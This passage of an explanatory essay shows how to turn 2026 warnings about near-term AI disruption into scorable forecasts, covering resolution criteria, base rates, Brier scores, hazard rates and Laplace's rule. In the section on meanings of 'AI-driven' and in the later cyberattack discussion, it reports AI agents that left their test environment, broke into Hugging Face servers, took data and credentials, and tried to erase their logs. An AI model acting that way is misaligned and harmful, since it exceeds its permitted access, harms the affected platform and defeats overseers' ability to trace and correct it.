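# Could AI cause economic or geopolitical disruption within weeks or months? How to judge short-range warnings

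## What the warnings say and what would settle them

A short-range warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public claim that AI may disrupt markets, jobs, computer networks or relations between states within weeks, months or at most about a year. Researchers, investors and people inside the AI companies have issued such warnings in open letters, viral essays and other forms. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer published one such essay in early 2026, and the warnings became sharper in tone that autumn. Others who follow the technology just as closely expect its effects to spread over years, because firms and governments reorganise slowly around a new tool. It is hard to tell whose forecasts are more accurate, since many of the warnings do not specify an event and a date.

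The most widely signed of these warnings came from economists. On 13 July 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and three co-organisers released "We Must Act Now" with more than 200 signatures, including sixteen from Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes the four-sentence statement's warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, with large job losses among the risks. Anton Korinek, an organiser and University of Virginia economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, gave a shorter span in his own comment, saying that earlier technologies left societies decades to adapt but AI "may give us only a few years".

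Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the list approached 2,000 names within days, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking* found the sceptics among the signatories more interesting than the warning itself. An 88-word text that both enthusiasts and sceptics can sign commits none of them to much about timing, and Michael Spence, one of the laureates, stressed how uncertain both the size and the timing of the effects were.

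Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, gave a much shorter span. On 16 September 2026 he spoke at a private Capitol Hill briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders had convened, which The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* had announced beforehand. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, which relies on NBC News.

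Leopold Aschenbrenner, a 25-year-old investor, published a long essay in June 2024 on the coming build-out of AI. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, judges that by May 2026 its forecasts about technology and infrastructure had largely proved right, while those about politics mostly had not. In a letter to his investors that circulated around the start of December 2026, Aschenbrenner estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion at the end of 2027, fifteen times the present rate, and $420 billion even under heavy restrictions. He also lists things he expects to become worthless, including company managers. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* notes that Anthropic is one of his fund's largest bets and that his wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. His claim is worth checking because he gains if investors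 believe it, but that doesn't suggest it is false.

More alarming statements followed in November. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance we’re in a world where, in six months," a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected this and similar remarks, and added that even in that community, most people still think the extreme risks are a few years away. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations and biographer of an AI pioneer, takes a middle position in an interview in *FP! Week In Review #41*. He says that frontier AI is progressing very fast but businesses are adopting it slowly, and recalls that people promised driverless taxis everywhere many years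 ago.

### The vocabulary of a forecast

A forecast gives a probability that a stated event will happen within a stated time. The *forecast window* is the period, with a start and end date, in which the event must happen to count. The *resolution criteria* are the written rules, including a named source, for deciding whether it happened.

A case from October 2026 shows why both are necessary. Someone leaked news of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, a day before the fix was ready. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, called it probably the worst day in the history of cybersecurity and opened a prediction market on whether a worse one would come before the end of the year. The window is clear, but "worse" could refer to the number of machines exposed, the money lost or the hospitals shut. Unless the market's rules pick a measure,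 two people could bet on opposite sides and both claim to have won.

A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, per month or per year. Forecasters calculate it from a set of past cases called the *reference class*, and the choice of that set can matter more than any later step. In July 2026, the semiconductor sector had its worst month since 2002, according to Fortune (2026), as traders came to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. From January 2003 to that July, one month in 283 was that bad, a base rate of about 0.35% a month. If the reference class starts in January 2024 instead, on the view that heavy AI spending has changed how the sector behaves, the rate is one in 31, or about 3%. The second rate is nine times the first and rests on a single event. Both rates are also inflated because the counts end with the bad month itself. Neither is the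 correct one, but if forecasters state which reference class they used, others can dispute the choice.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of calibration, and a forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance isn't proved wrong if it happens.

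The *Brier score* turns a record into a number. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, and lower is better. Take ten quarters, in one of which a crash occurs, and two forecasters who repeat the same figure every quarter:

10% each time: (9 × 0.10² + 1 × 0.90²) ÷ 10 = 0.09  
60% each time: (9 × 0.60² + 1 × 0.40²) ÷ 10 = 0.34

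The score penalizes alarmist forecasters heavily and complacent ones only lightly. Someone who says 0% every quarter scores 0.10, barely worse than the forecaster who had the frequency exactly right. This is a real weakness for rare and damaging events, because the two forecasters score almost the same even though one would have been much better prepared.

A *superforecaster* is someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, which score many people on the same questions about what will happen by a given date. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues popularized the term. None of the people quoted above made their statements in such a tournament.

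### Scenarios, conditions and deadlines

People often mistake scenarios for forecasts. A *scenario* describes how events could unfold, without claiming that they probably will. AI 2040, a sequel to the widely read AI 2027 scenario, has a branch in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In that branch, real output grows by 50% in 2032 and employment falls to 12%. *FP! Week In Review #41* finds those economics absurd. Whether or not that criticism is right, the exact figures are not predictions, and no outcome in 2032 would prove them wrong, because the scenario gives no probability for that path. Citrini Research's essay on an AI-led market crash and the OECD's downside scenario also describe possible paths.

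Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely to come true as a whole. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power). A reader who finds every step plausible can easily conclude that the ending is probable.

A *conditional warning* applies only if some condition holds, so it goes untested if the condition fails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, writes that AI able to do all remote work or to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but adds, "We also might not." Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, hedged similarly when she said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Turning such a remark into a forecast requires the probability that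 the condition holds and the probability of the outcome if it does.

Hinton's answer is a claim about how much time is left to act. Similarly, a doctor who gives a patient a year to stop smoking means that after about a year the damage may be past preventing, though the illness itself could come much later. Several newspapers lost this distinction between the deadline for acting and the date of the harm. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* stayed fairly close to his meaning, giving humans a year or so to control AI. Mathrubhumi's *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?* (2026) said AI might escape human control within a year, which turns the deadline for precautions into a date for the disaster. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* puts the words directly after his remark that many researchers expect superintelligence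 in a few years, so "maybe a year" reads as its arrival date. An outsider cannot easily check the wording, because the meeting was closed, and accounts differ even on where Hinton gave the warning. NDTV Profit reports that he gave it in the room, while Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reports that he gave it on his way out.

Christiano's remark comes closest to a forecast because it has an event and a window that ends around May 2027. But it has no number, and "a reasonable chance" could mean 5% to one listener and 40% to another. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, wrote that an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop in which AI improves AI, seems set to happen in 2027 "after all". He gives a window too, but there is no agreed test for when such an explosion has begun. Aschenbrenner's revenue figure is easier to check than any of these. Anthropic is now a listed company, and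 $300 billion of revenue in the last quarter of 2027 would amount to the rate he names. But according to Hindustan Times, his view is that revenue could reach that rate, so a shortfall would not show he was wrong.

### Hinton's remark as a question

Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* cites Hinton's odds of 10% to 20% that AI wipes out humanity, with no date attached. It would be wrong to use those odds as the missing probability for "maybe a year", because the two estimates concern different events.

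A version that someone could settle has to name the action, the failure and the judge. The remark itself points to the action, since Hinton also told reporters that AI would get out of control "unless we do something". Congress has a candidate for the something: Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, under which developers would have to keep the technical means to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. One possible wording is this:

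Suppose no US federal law in force on 16 September 2027 requires developers of the most capable AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. Will a developer or a US government agency then confirm, by 16 September 2028, that an AI system has run for at least 30 days while its developer was unable to stop it?

A forecaster can put a probability on that question, and in two years almost everyone would agree on the answer. But the rewording has drawbacks. Thirty days is an arbitrary line, and "out of control" surely covers slower processes, such as a government coming to depend on systems it no longer understands. The confirmation has to come from bodies that may not know, or may prefer not to tell. If Congress passes the law, the question is void and Hinton's warning goes unscored, even though it may have helped the law pass. The biggest problem is that nothing observable happens on the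 day it becomes too late for safeguards. The question's second year is a guess at how long the consequences would take to show, and a "no" in September 2028 could just mean that they take longer. The question therefore tests a claim close to Hinton's but not the same, and the answer is still useful as long as nobody reports it as a verdict on the original.

### Three meanings of "AI-driven"

Warnings about AI-driven disruption mix at least three mechanisms. One is that AI can be the tool of harm, including when it does damage nobody ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mint reports that they got into dozens of servers and took data and credentials, through steps that no human had directly commanded.

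AI can also cause the large-scale job displacement that "We Must Act Now" warns about. Investments in AI can lose value too, and the July fall in chip shares is a small example. Fortune, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Aschenbrenner's fund had borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of its own capital. At that level of borrowing, a fall of 20% to 25% across the whole portfolio would wipe out the fund's own capital.

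These mechanisms can depend on opposite conditions. Mass replacement of workers requires AI to perform well and spread fast, while an investment bust requires only disappointing revenue, which is most likely if AI spreads slowly. Someone who predicts "AI-driven disruption" without specifying the mechanism can claim to be right in either case, so the prediction is not very informative. The mechanisms can also reinforce one another. For example, a bust that starts in chip shares can lead to layoffs even if AI has not taken over any jobs.

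### The four test questions

The following questions bring these distinctions to bear on one window, 1 January to 31 March 2027.

1. Markets: will the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, close at least 20% below its last close of 2026, with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) or the Federal Reserve naming AI as a main cause?
2. Cyberattack: will an attack run largely by AI agents do more than $15 billion of damage?
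3. States: will the United States or China recall its ambassador from the other, or use force against it, naming an AI system or an AI-run attack as the reason?
4. Jobs: will US unemployment in March 2027 be at least one percentage point above December 2026, with the Federal Reserve or the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) naming AI as a main cause?

The events must fall inside the ninety-day window, but findings on their cause and damage may arrive up to 31 December 2027, because official bodies are slow to report. Four answers of "no" would count against people who expect upheaval by the spring. They would not refute "We Must Act Now", because ninety days is a small part of the ten years it covers.

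A "yes" to each question requires both an event and a finding about its cause, so it is less likely than the event alone. If a crash has a 4% chance, and there is a 50% chance that one of the named bodies then blames AI, the probability of a "yes" is 2%. A "no" can mean either a calm quarter or a crash that officials explained in another way, so it makes sense to record the two separately.

In markets, a 20% fall conventionally marks a bear market. Investors usually measure it from the latest peak, but the last close of the year is a single figure that anyone can look up. Its drawback is that it already includes losses from late 2026. The cause of a fall will be harder to settle than its size. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, says that in November 2026, while the chip-maker Nvidia was looking for a new chief executive, the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate the old one,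 Jensen Huang. One economist would blame such a fall on a vacancy at the top of one company, while another would answer that the company was only so important because of the AI boom. The question requires AI to be "a main cause", so a passing mention in a list of ten factors should not be enough.

The $15 billion threshold for a cyberattack is based on the NotPetya attack of 2017, usually cited as the costliest on record. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, which is somewhat over $13 billion in today's money, so an attack that met the threshold would set a new record even after inflation. No official body routinely publishes damage totals, so judging whether an attack met the threshold will depend on a public estimate from a government or from a firm that models insured losses. Such estimates can differ severalfold.

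The phrase "run largely by AI agents" will be harder to apply. It should mean that agents chose and carried out most of the steps, not that human attackers used AI to write their emails. Rebecca Patterson, the host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Mind the Gaps* (2026), described a huge rise in cyberattacks during 2026 and said "some of them at least" were AI-enabled. Public knowledge is about that precise. Investigators need logs, and the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to erase theirs. Failures that are not attacks do not count under the wording above, however expensive they are. Mowshowitz wrote in November about a week of such incidents, which the victims blamed on an overload of AI traffic or a hurried security patch.

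The question about states counts acts that governments perform publicly on a known date. Sanctions and export controls on chips would set too low a bar, because Washington and Beijing use them in ordinary times. Recalling an ambassador is rarer. China did so in June 1995, after the United States let Taiwan's president visit. Only armed force counts as force here, because the two countries' cyber operations against each other are too frequent and too secret to score. The question relies on the acting government's own account of why it acted, which makes it easy to settle but also lets governments evade it. A state that has suffered an AI-run attack may not want to admit how well it worked, and may give another reason for its reply or strike back covertly. This makes the question the most likely of the four to miss a real crisis.

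A one-point rise in the unemployment rate within three months would mean roughly 1.7 million more people out of work. The rate rose faster than that between December 2008 and March 2009, during the financial crisis, so this threshold is about the pace of a severe recession. A half-point rise could come from an ordinary downturn. The starting and ending rates should both be the seasonally adjusted figures in the BLS report for March, since the bureau revises its data.

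The bureau counts the unemployed but seldom explains why their number has risen, so most of the judging would fall to the Federal Reserve, on a question that divides economists. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists from about June 2026, in which half expected AI to bring no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. The wording also covers unemployment from an investment bust as well as from AI replacing workers. A "yes" would need a note on which of the two the Federal Reserve meant, because an investment bust could raise unemployment even if AI had replaced hardly anyone.

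## How likely and how soon are separate questions

All four test questions cover the same ninety days, from January to March 2027, but most published estimates of AI risk cover a year, several years or the rest of the century. To convert a long-term estimate into a short-term one, a forecaster has to assume how the risk is spread over the longer period. Many people skip that step and treat a large risk as though it must also be near. The calculation is short, and it often turns an alarming figure into a small one for any given month. It can also raise the near-term figure, because some events that will probably never happen would come soon if they came at all.

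### Hazard rate and cumulative probability

The *cumulative probability* of an event is the chance that it has happened by a given date. It never falls as the date moves later. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet, and it can rise or fall over time. A new car's hazard rate for breakdowns is fairly high in the first weeks, when faulty parts fail, then stays low for years and rises as the car wears out.

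The link between the two runs through the chance that nothing has happened so far. Suppose a risk has a 10% chance of striking in any month, provided it has not struck before. The chance of a quiet first month is 90%, of two quiet months 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and of three about 73%, so the cumulative probability goes 10%, 19%, 27%. Adding 10% each month would give 30% after three months and an impossible 120% after a year, because it ignores that later months matter only if the earlier ones were quiet. If the periods become shorter and shorter, the repeated multiplication turns into an exponential:

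P(by t) = 1 − exp(−∫h), with the integral running from now to time t

Here h is the hazard rate, and the integral adds it up over the whole period. Statisticians call that sum the cumulative hazard. For small risks, it almost equals the probability. For example, a cumulative hazard of 0.05 gives a 4.9% chance.

If an event's hazard stays at any fixed level above zero, however low, the event is certain to happen in the long run. So if an event may never happen, its hazard must eventually fall toward zero.

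Three hypothetical risks show how much timing matters. The early risk has a 30% chance of happening within ten years, with nine-tenths of its cumulative hazard in the first two years. The late risk has the same 30% chance, but nine-tenths of its cumulative hazard is in the last two years. The rare but prompt risk has only a 5% chance over the ten years, with nine-tenths of its cumulative hazard in the first year.

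| Risk | Next three months | First year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.9% | 14.8% | 30% |
| Late | 0.1% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Rare but prompt | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5% |

Over ten years the late risk is six times as likely as the rare one, but over the next three months it is only a tenth as likely. A ministry planning for the decade and a trader planning for the quarter would be right to rank them in opposite order. A severe allergic reaction to a vaccine, for example, is rare but prompt. It follows roughly one dose in a million, usually within minutes, so clinics ask people to wait 15 minutes before going home.

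Some estimates of catastrophe from AI follow this pattern too. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety cited figures from the forecasting site Metaculus that gave a 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 50% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happens, comes by 2035. Together these imply a chance of about 2.5% by 2035. If the risk were constant over 75 years, a 5% total would mean less than 0.7% per decade. So someone who accepts the Metaculus figures thinks the catastrophe is unlikely this century but still has reason to worry most about the next ten years.

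### From years to months and weeks

If the hazard is constant, the conversion takes one step. Take a 14% chance in a year, a figure from forecasts on cyberattacks and crises between states. The chance of getting through the year is 0.86, and the chance of getting through part of it is 0.86 raised to that fraction of a year:

quarter: 1 − 0.86^(1/4) = 3.7%  
month: 1 − 0.86^(1/12) = 1.25%  
week: 1 − 0.86^(1/52) = 0.3%

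Simple division gives 3.5%, 1.2% and 0.3%, which is close enough for most purposes, but it understates large risks. At a constant hazard, an event with a 90% chance of happening within a year has a 44% chance of happening within three months, about twice the 22.5% that division gives.

People tend to round a monthly risk as small as 1.25% down to zero. The risk over a year then also appears to be zero, when it is actually 14%. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence that such rounding does harm. It drew on tournaments funded by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts. Rounding the superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate. The chapter also describes the seven-point verbal scale that US intelligence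 analysts use, whose lowest label is "remote". Monthly risks of 0.4% and 2.7% could easily both get that label, though one is almost seven times the other.

A five-year figure shrinks further when converted to weeks or months. One widely reported five-year figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible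 to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once assuming the world adds no new precautions against AI risk and once assuming it takes practical, cost-effective ones.

Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, such as a global collapse of democracy. Without new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of such harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

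If the risk is constant over time, a 10% chance over five years is about 0.18% a month, or 0.5% for the ninety days of the test questions. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities becomes 0.4% a month and 1.2% for the ninety days. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary page for the survey, notes that most established risk-management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". A risk of 0.18% a month can be intolerable because these frameworks are used to decide whether a danger is bad enough to require action. A nuclear plant with those odds would have to close, even though it would almost certainly get through the next month without an accident.

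The definition of catastrophe also matters. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI acquires the means to build dangerous weapons or causes harm on a scale that costs millions of lives. But under the survey's definition, a $100 billion loss with no deaths is also catastrophic. US agencies typically value a prevented death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to at least a hundred times that loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not match. Samotsvety asked only about deaths and estimated a 10% chance that AI will cause more than a million in a single year within the next decade. That is about 0.09% a month, less than a quarter of the survey's figure for dangerous capabilities. The six forecasters' answers ranged from 1% to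 40%, so even this narrower estimate is very uncertain.

The survey doesn't give an overall monthly risk from AI. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into one figure, since they did not ask for a joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If the smaller risks only ever struck together with the largest, it would be 21.5%, the chance of the largest alone. The survey results don't show where the overall risk lies between those two figures.

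The individual figures may be too high. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves, and past research has found that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. According to the survey, its results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that would be true even if the platforms' forecast was 1% where the panel's was 10%.

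Short windows raise a further problem, because hazard arithmetic is meant for events that happen on a date. Several of the 24 risks, including inequality, environmental damage and the concentration of power, build up over years. A figure of 0.18% a month therefore makes reasonable sense for a cyberattack but very little for inequality. In pilot tests the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. If losses add up over the five years, a type of fraud that costs $25 billion a year would reach the new threshold after four years without any single catastrophic event.

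### When the hazard is rising

A constant hazard is a crude assumption for a technology that changes every few months. If the hazard instead doubles every four months, while the chance for the whole year stays at 14%, the cumulative hazards for the year's three four-month periods are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, so only a seventh of the total falls in the first period.

| Period, given no event before it | Constant hazard | Doubling every four months |
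|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| First month | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| First quarter | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Last quarter | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| Last month | 1.25% | 2.7% |

If the total risk for the year is fixed, acceleration makes the next few weeks safer because more of the risk falls later in the year. The shift is larger over a longer period. If the hazard doubles every year and the five-year total is 10%, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.3% in the first year and 5.3% in the fifth, assuming none has happened before then.

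Someone who says that a risk is accelerating could reasonably object to holding the year's total fixed at 14%, since they may mean that 14% is too low. An alternative is to keep the first month's hazard at 1.25%, as in the constant case, and have the hazard double every four months. The chance for the year then rises from 14% to 37%, enough to change plans for the year, but the chance for the first quarter rises only from 3.7% to 4.4%.

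The danger over the next few weeks therefore depends on how high the hazard is now. A hazard that rises steeply from a very low level can stay low for a long time, so an accelerating risk does not by itself make those weeks dangerous. Evidence about the present level would include how often smaller incidents of the same type happen and how close they come to serious harm. Improvements in AI capabilities are mostly evidence about how fast the hazard is rising.

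The exception is growth that is fast compared with the window. A hazard that doubles every week would make the next four weeks more than five times as dangerous as they would be at the current rate. Anyone who argues from acceleration to danger within a month needs a reason to believe that the hazard is doubling within days or weeks.

### A median date with a condition attached

Some surveys ask when something will happen, and the resulting dates are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that can match people at most mental work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

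The definition required a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

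A heading in the same post gives the result as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which drops the condition. Most readers would take this as a 50% chance by 2050, but the answers imply less:

by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%  
by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%  
by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance reaches 50% between the last two dates, at around 2057 if the probability rises evenly. A seven-year error matters little for a question about early 2027. But the same mistake with nearer dates could do real damage, for example if someone said "probably not, but if it happens, then by March" and the press reported only "by March".

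The 40% is only approximate because it multiplies two medians that may come from different people. In a hypothetical panel of three, one member gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. The others answer 95% and 50%, and 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real survey, but multiplying each member's two answers gives chances of 16%, 47.5% and 27% for arrival by 2050, and the median of those is 27%. If the same numbers were paired differently, that median could be 47.5%. We would need the real panel's individual answers to know which figure is closer.

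The question also depends on what the panel will agree on, which may lag behind what exists. Questions about a panel's own views have caused trouble in this project before. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after another reader traced an error to such a question.

The form of a question can also change the answer. Someone who doubts that AGI will ever arrive can't express that doubt directly when asked "When will AGI arrive?" They have to name a distant year or answer as though arrival were certain. In their surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace and her colleagues have asked some people for the year by which a milestone becomes 50% likely and others for its probability by a given year. The people asked for a probability have tended to put the milestone later.

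The 2026 panel shows a similar inconsistency between forecasts of a level and of a date. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, in hours of skilled human work. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the record would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. But when asked when it would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, which at the same pace would lead to eight hours around the end of 2027, but the public's median date was 2037.

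People may expect progress to slow, which would explain part of the gap, and here too the medians may come from different people. But a slowdown sharp enough to turn one year into ten is hard to believe, and the public probably answered the two questions without checking one against the other. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result nearly reached the median answer to the level question within three weeks, although the forecast was for the end of December.

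### Forecasters who ignore the window

Experiments on forecasters show the same neglect of time more directly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied what he called scope insensitivity. For instance, people say they would pay about the same amount to save 2,000 birds from dying as to save 200,000. He predicted that forecasters would treat time in the same way. They would weigh the arguments for and against an event, form a general sense of how likely it was, and give the same probability however long the time window was.

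Barbara Mellers tested this with questions such as whether Bashar al-Assad's government would fall in Syria, then in civil war. She asked one randomly chosen group about the next three months and another about the next six. Ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

The first pair of answers looks odd under the hazard formula. If Assad had a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six, then after surviving the first three months he had only a 1.7% chance of falling in the next three. His risk would have had to drop almost to nothing at the three-month mark. At a constant hazard, 40% over three months means 64% over six. The superforecasters' answers imply a 15% chance in the first three months and, if he survived those, about 11% in the next three, which is a modest and defensible decline. Each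 forecaster saw only one version of the question, so the superforecasters must have considered the length of the window without being prompted.

The Assad result is the most extreme of its kind. On other questions, ordinary forecasters did adjust for the time frame, but too little. In a seminar that Edge published, Tetlock said regular forecasters had trouble distinguishing Assad's chances of falling within six months from his chances within twelve. He attributed this to substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, lists sensitivity to the time frame among the habits that set the best forecasters apart. Their general accuracy does not look like luck, since *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they kept it up across hundreds of questions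 and a wide range of topics. It is harder to say how much of it comes from attention to the time frame.

Assad's government did fall in December 2024, more than a decade after many observers first called it doomed. The arguments about its weakness always had some merit, but they were much better evidence that it could fall than that it would fall in a particular quarter. Many arguments about AI have the same limitation. A reader convinced by an essay that AI systems are becoming hard to control may well put the chance of disruption at 20%, and may then give the same 20% whether the deadline is next spring or 2032.

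A simple way to check a forecast is to estimate the probability for several time windows. If the risk is constant over time, a 40% chance within twelve months implies about a 12% chance within three. Someone whose three-month figure is nearly the same as their twelve-month figure should be able to explain why almost all the danger falls in the first three months.

### Events that have never happened

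These conversions all start from a probability for some window, but a new type of event may have no past record to estimate it from. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that leaves the United States completely defenceless, which has no reference class, perhaps because nothing like it has ever occurred. Zero past events suggests a base rate of zero, which is too low for anything that could happen.

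The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way round this. If an event has happened in s of the past n periods, his rule puts its chance in the next period at:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then updates on the record. This has the same effect as adding to the record one imaginary period with the event and one without. If the event has not happened in n past periods, the chance that it happens in the next period is 1 ÷ (n + 2), and the chance of at least one event in the next m periods is m ÷ (n + m + 1).

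The rule can be applied to nuclear war using only a count of years. Two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no nuclear-armed state has used one on another. The years 1950 to 2026 make 77 years without such an attack, so the rule gives a probability of 1 ÷ 79, or 1.3%, for 2027, and 10 ÷ 88, or 11%, for the ten years from 2027. People who study the subject disagree widely about the risk, but neither number is absurd.

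The weakness appears once the starting date is open to dispute. Section one's version of Hinton's warning asked whether an AI system will run for at least 30 days while its developer is unable to stop it. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a case. With very short periods, the rule simplifies to the length of the window divided by the length of the quiet stretch plus the window. For the first quarter of 2027 it gives:

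counting from 1956, when researchers founded the field: 0.35%  
counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022: 5.8%  
counting from the start of 2025, as companies began to sell AI agents: 11%

The choice of starting date alone makes the highest figure about thirty times the lowest. Later dates are easier to defend because no system in 1956 could have evaded anyone. But a shorter record makes the answer depend more on Laplace's starting assumption and less on what has happened.

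The rule also gives the same probability to every event that hasn't happened over the same period, however far-fetched. AI has not caused a famine in the two years since the start of 2025, so the rule gives an 11% chance that it will cause one in the quarter. Across twenty such events, it implies that about two will happen by the end of March. The rule also assumes a constant rate, so it can't reflect a risk that has risen since the count began.

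Records of smaller events of the same type can improve the estimate. Samotsvety compared methods for estimating the chance of a solar storm as large as that of 1859, the most powerful on record. With one such storm in 165 years, Laplace's rule gives 2 ÷ 167, about 1.2% a year, or 11.3% a decade. David Roodman, then a researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell and its partner Open Philanthropy, had used records of the many weaker storms to estimate how much rarer storms become with size. His best estimate for a storm like that of 1859 was 0.7% a decade, although his 95% range reached 11.9%. Cybersecurity has a long record of smaller attacks that could support a similar calculation. There are still few cases of AI systems escaping their developers' control, and it is not yet clear whether large ones would follow the same pattern as small ones.

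## Why a risk might strike suddenly

A hazard rate taken from past cases can be far too low for a risk that has only recently become possible. People who expect AI to cause a shock within months usually give one of four reasons for not relying on past cases. First, a capability that grows at a steady rate can pass a dangerous level with little warning. Second, investors or governments can rush to act because each expects the others to do so. Third, existing AI systems may be able to do much more than anyone uses them for. Fourth, AI may be speeding up the research that produces better AI. Even if AI progress stopped, investors could still panic, and people could suddenly start using existing systems more widely.

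### Steady growth toward a dangerous level

Suppose that an AI capability doubles every four months and becomes dangerous at some fixed level. It is at half that level four months before it becomes dangerous, one eighth a year before, and one sixty-fourth two years before. Someone who measures it two years before and again a year later sees it rise from under 2% of the dangerous level to 12.5%. If they assume it will keep rising by the same amount each year, they will expect it to become dangerous in another eight years, when it will actually take one. Many people made this mistake with Covid-19 cases in early 2020.

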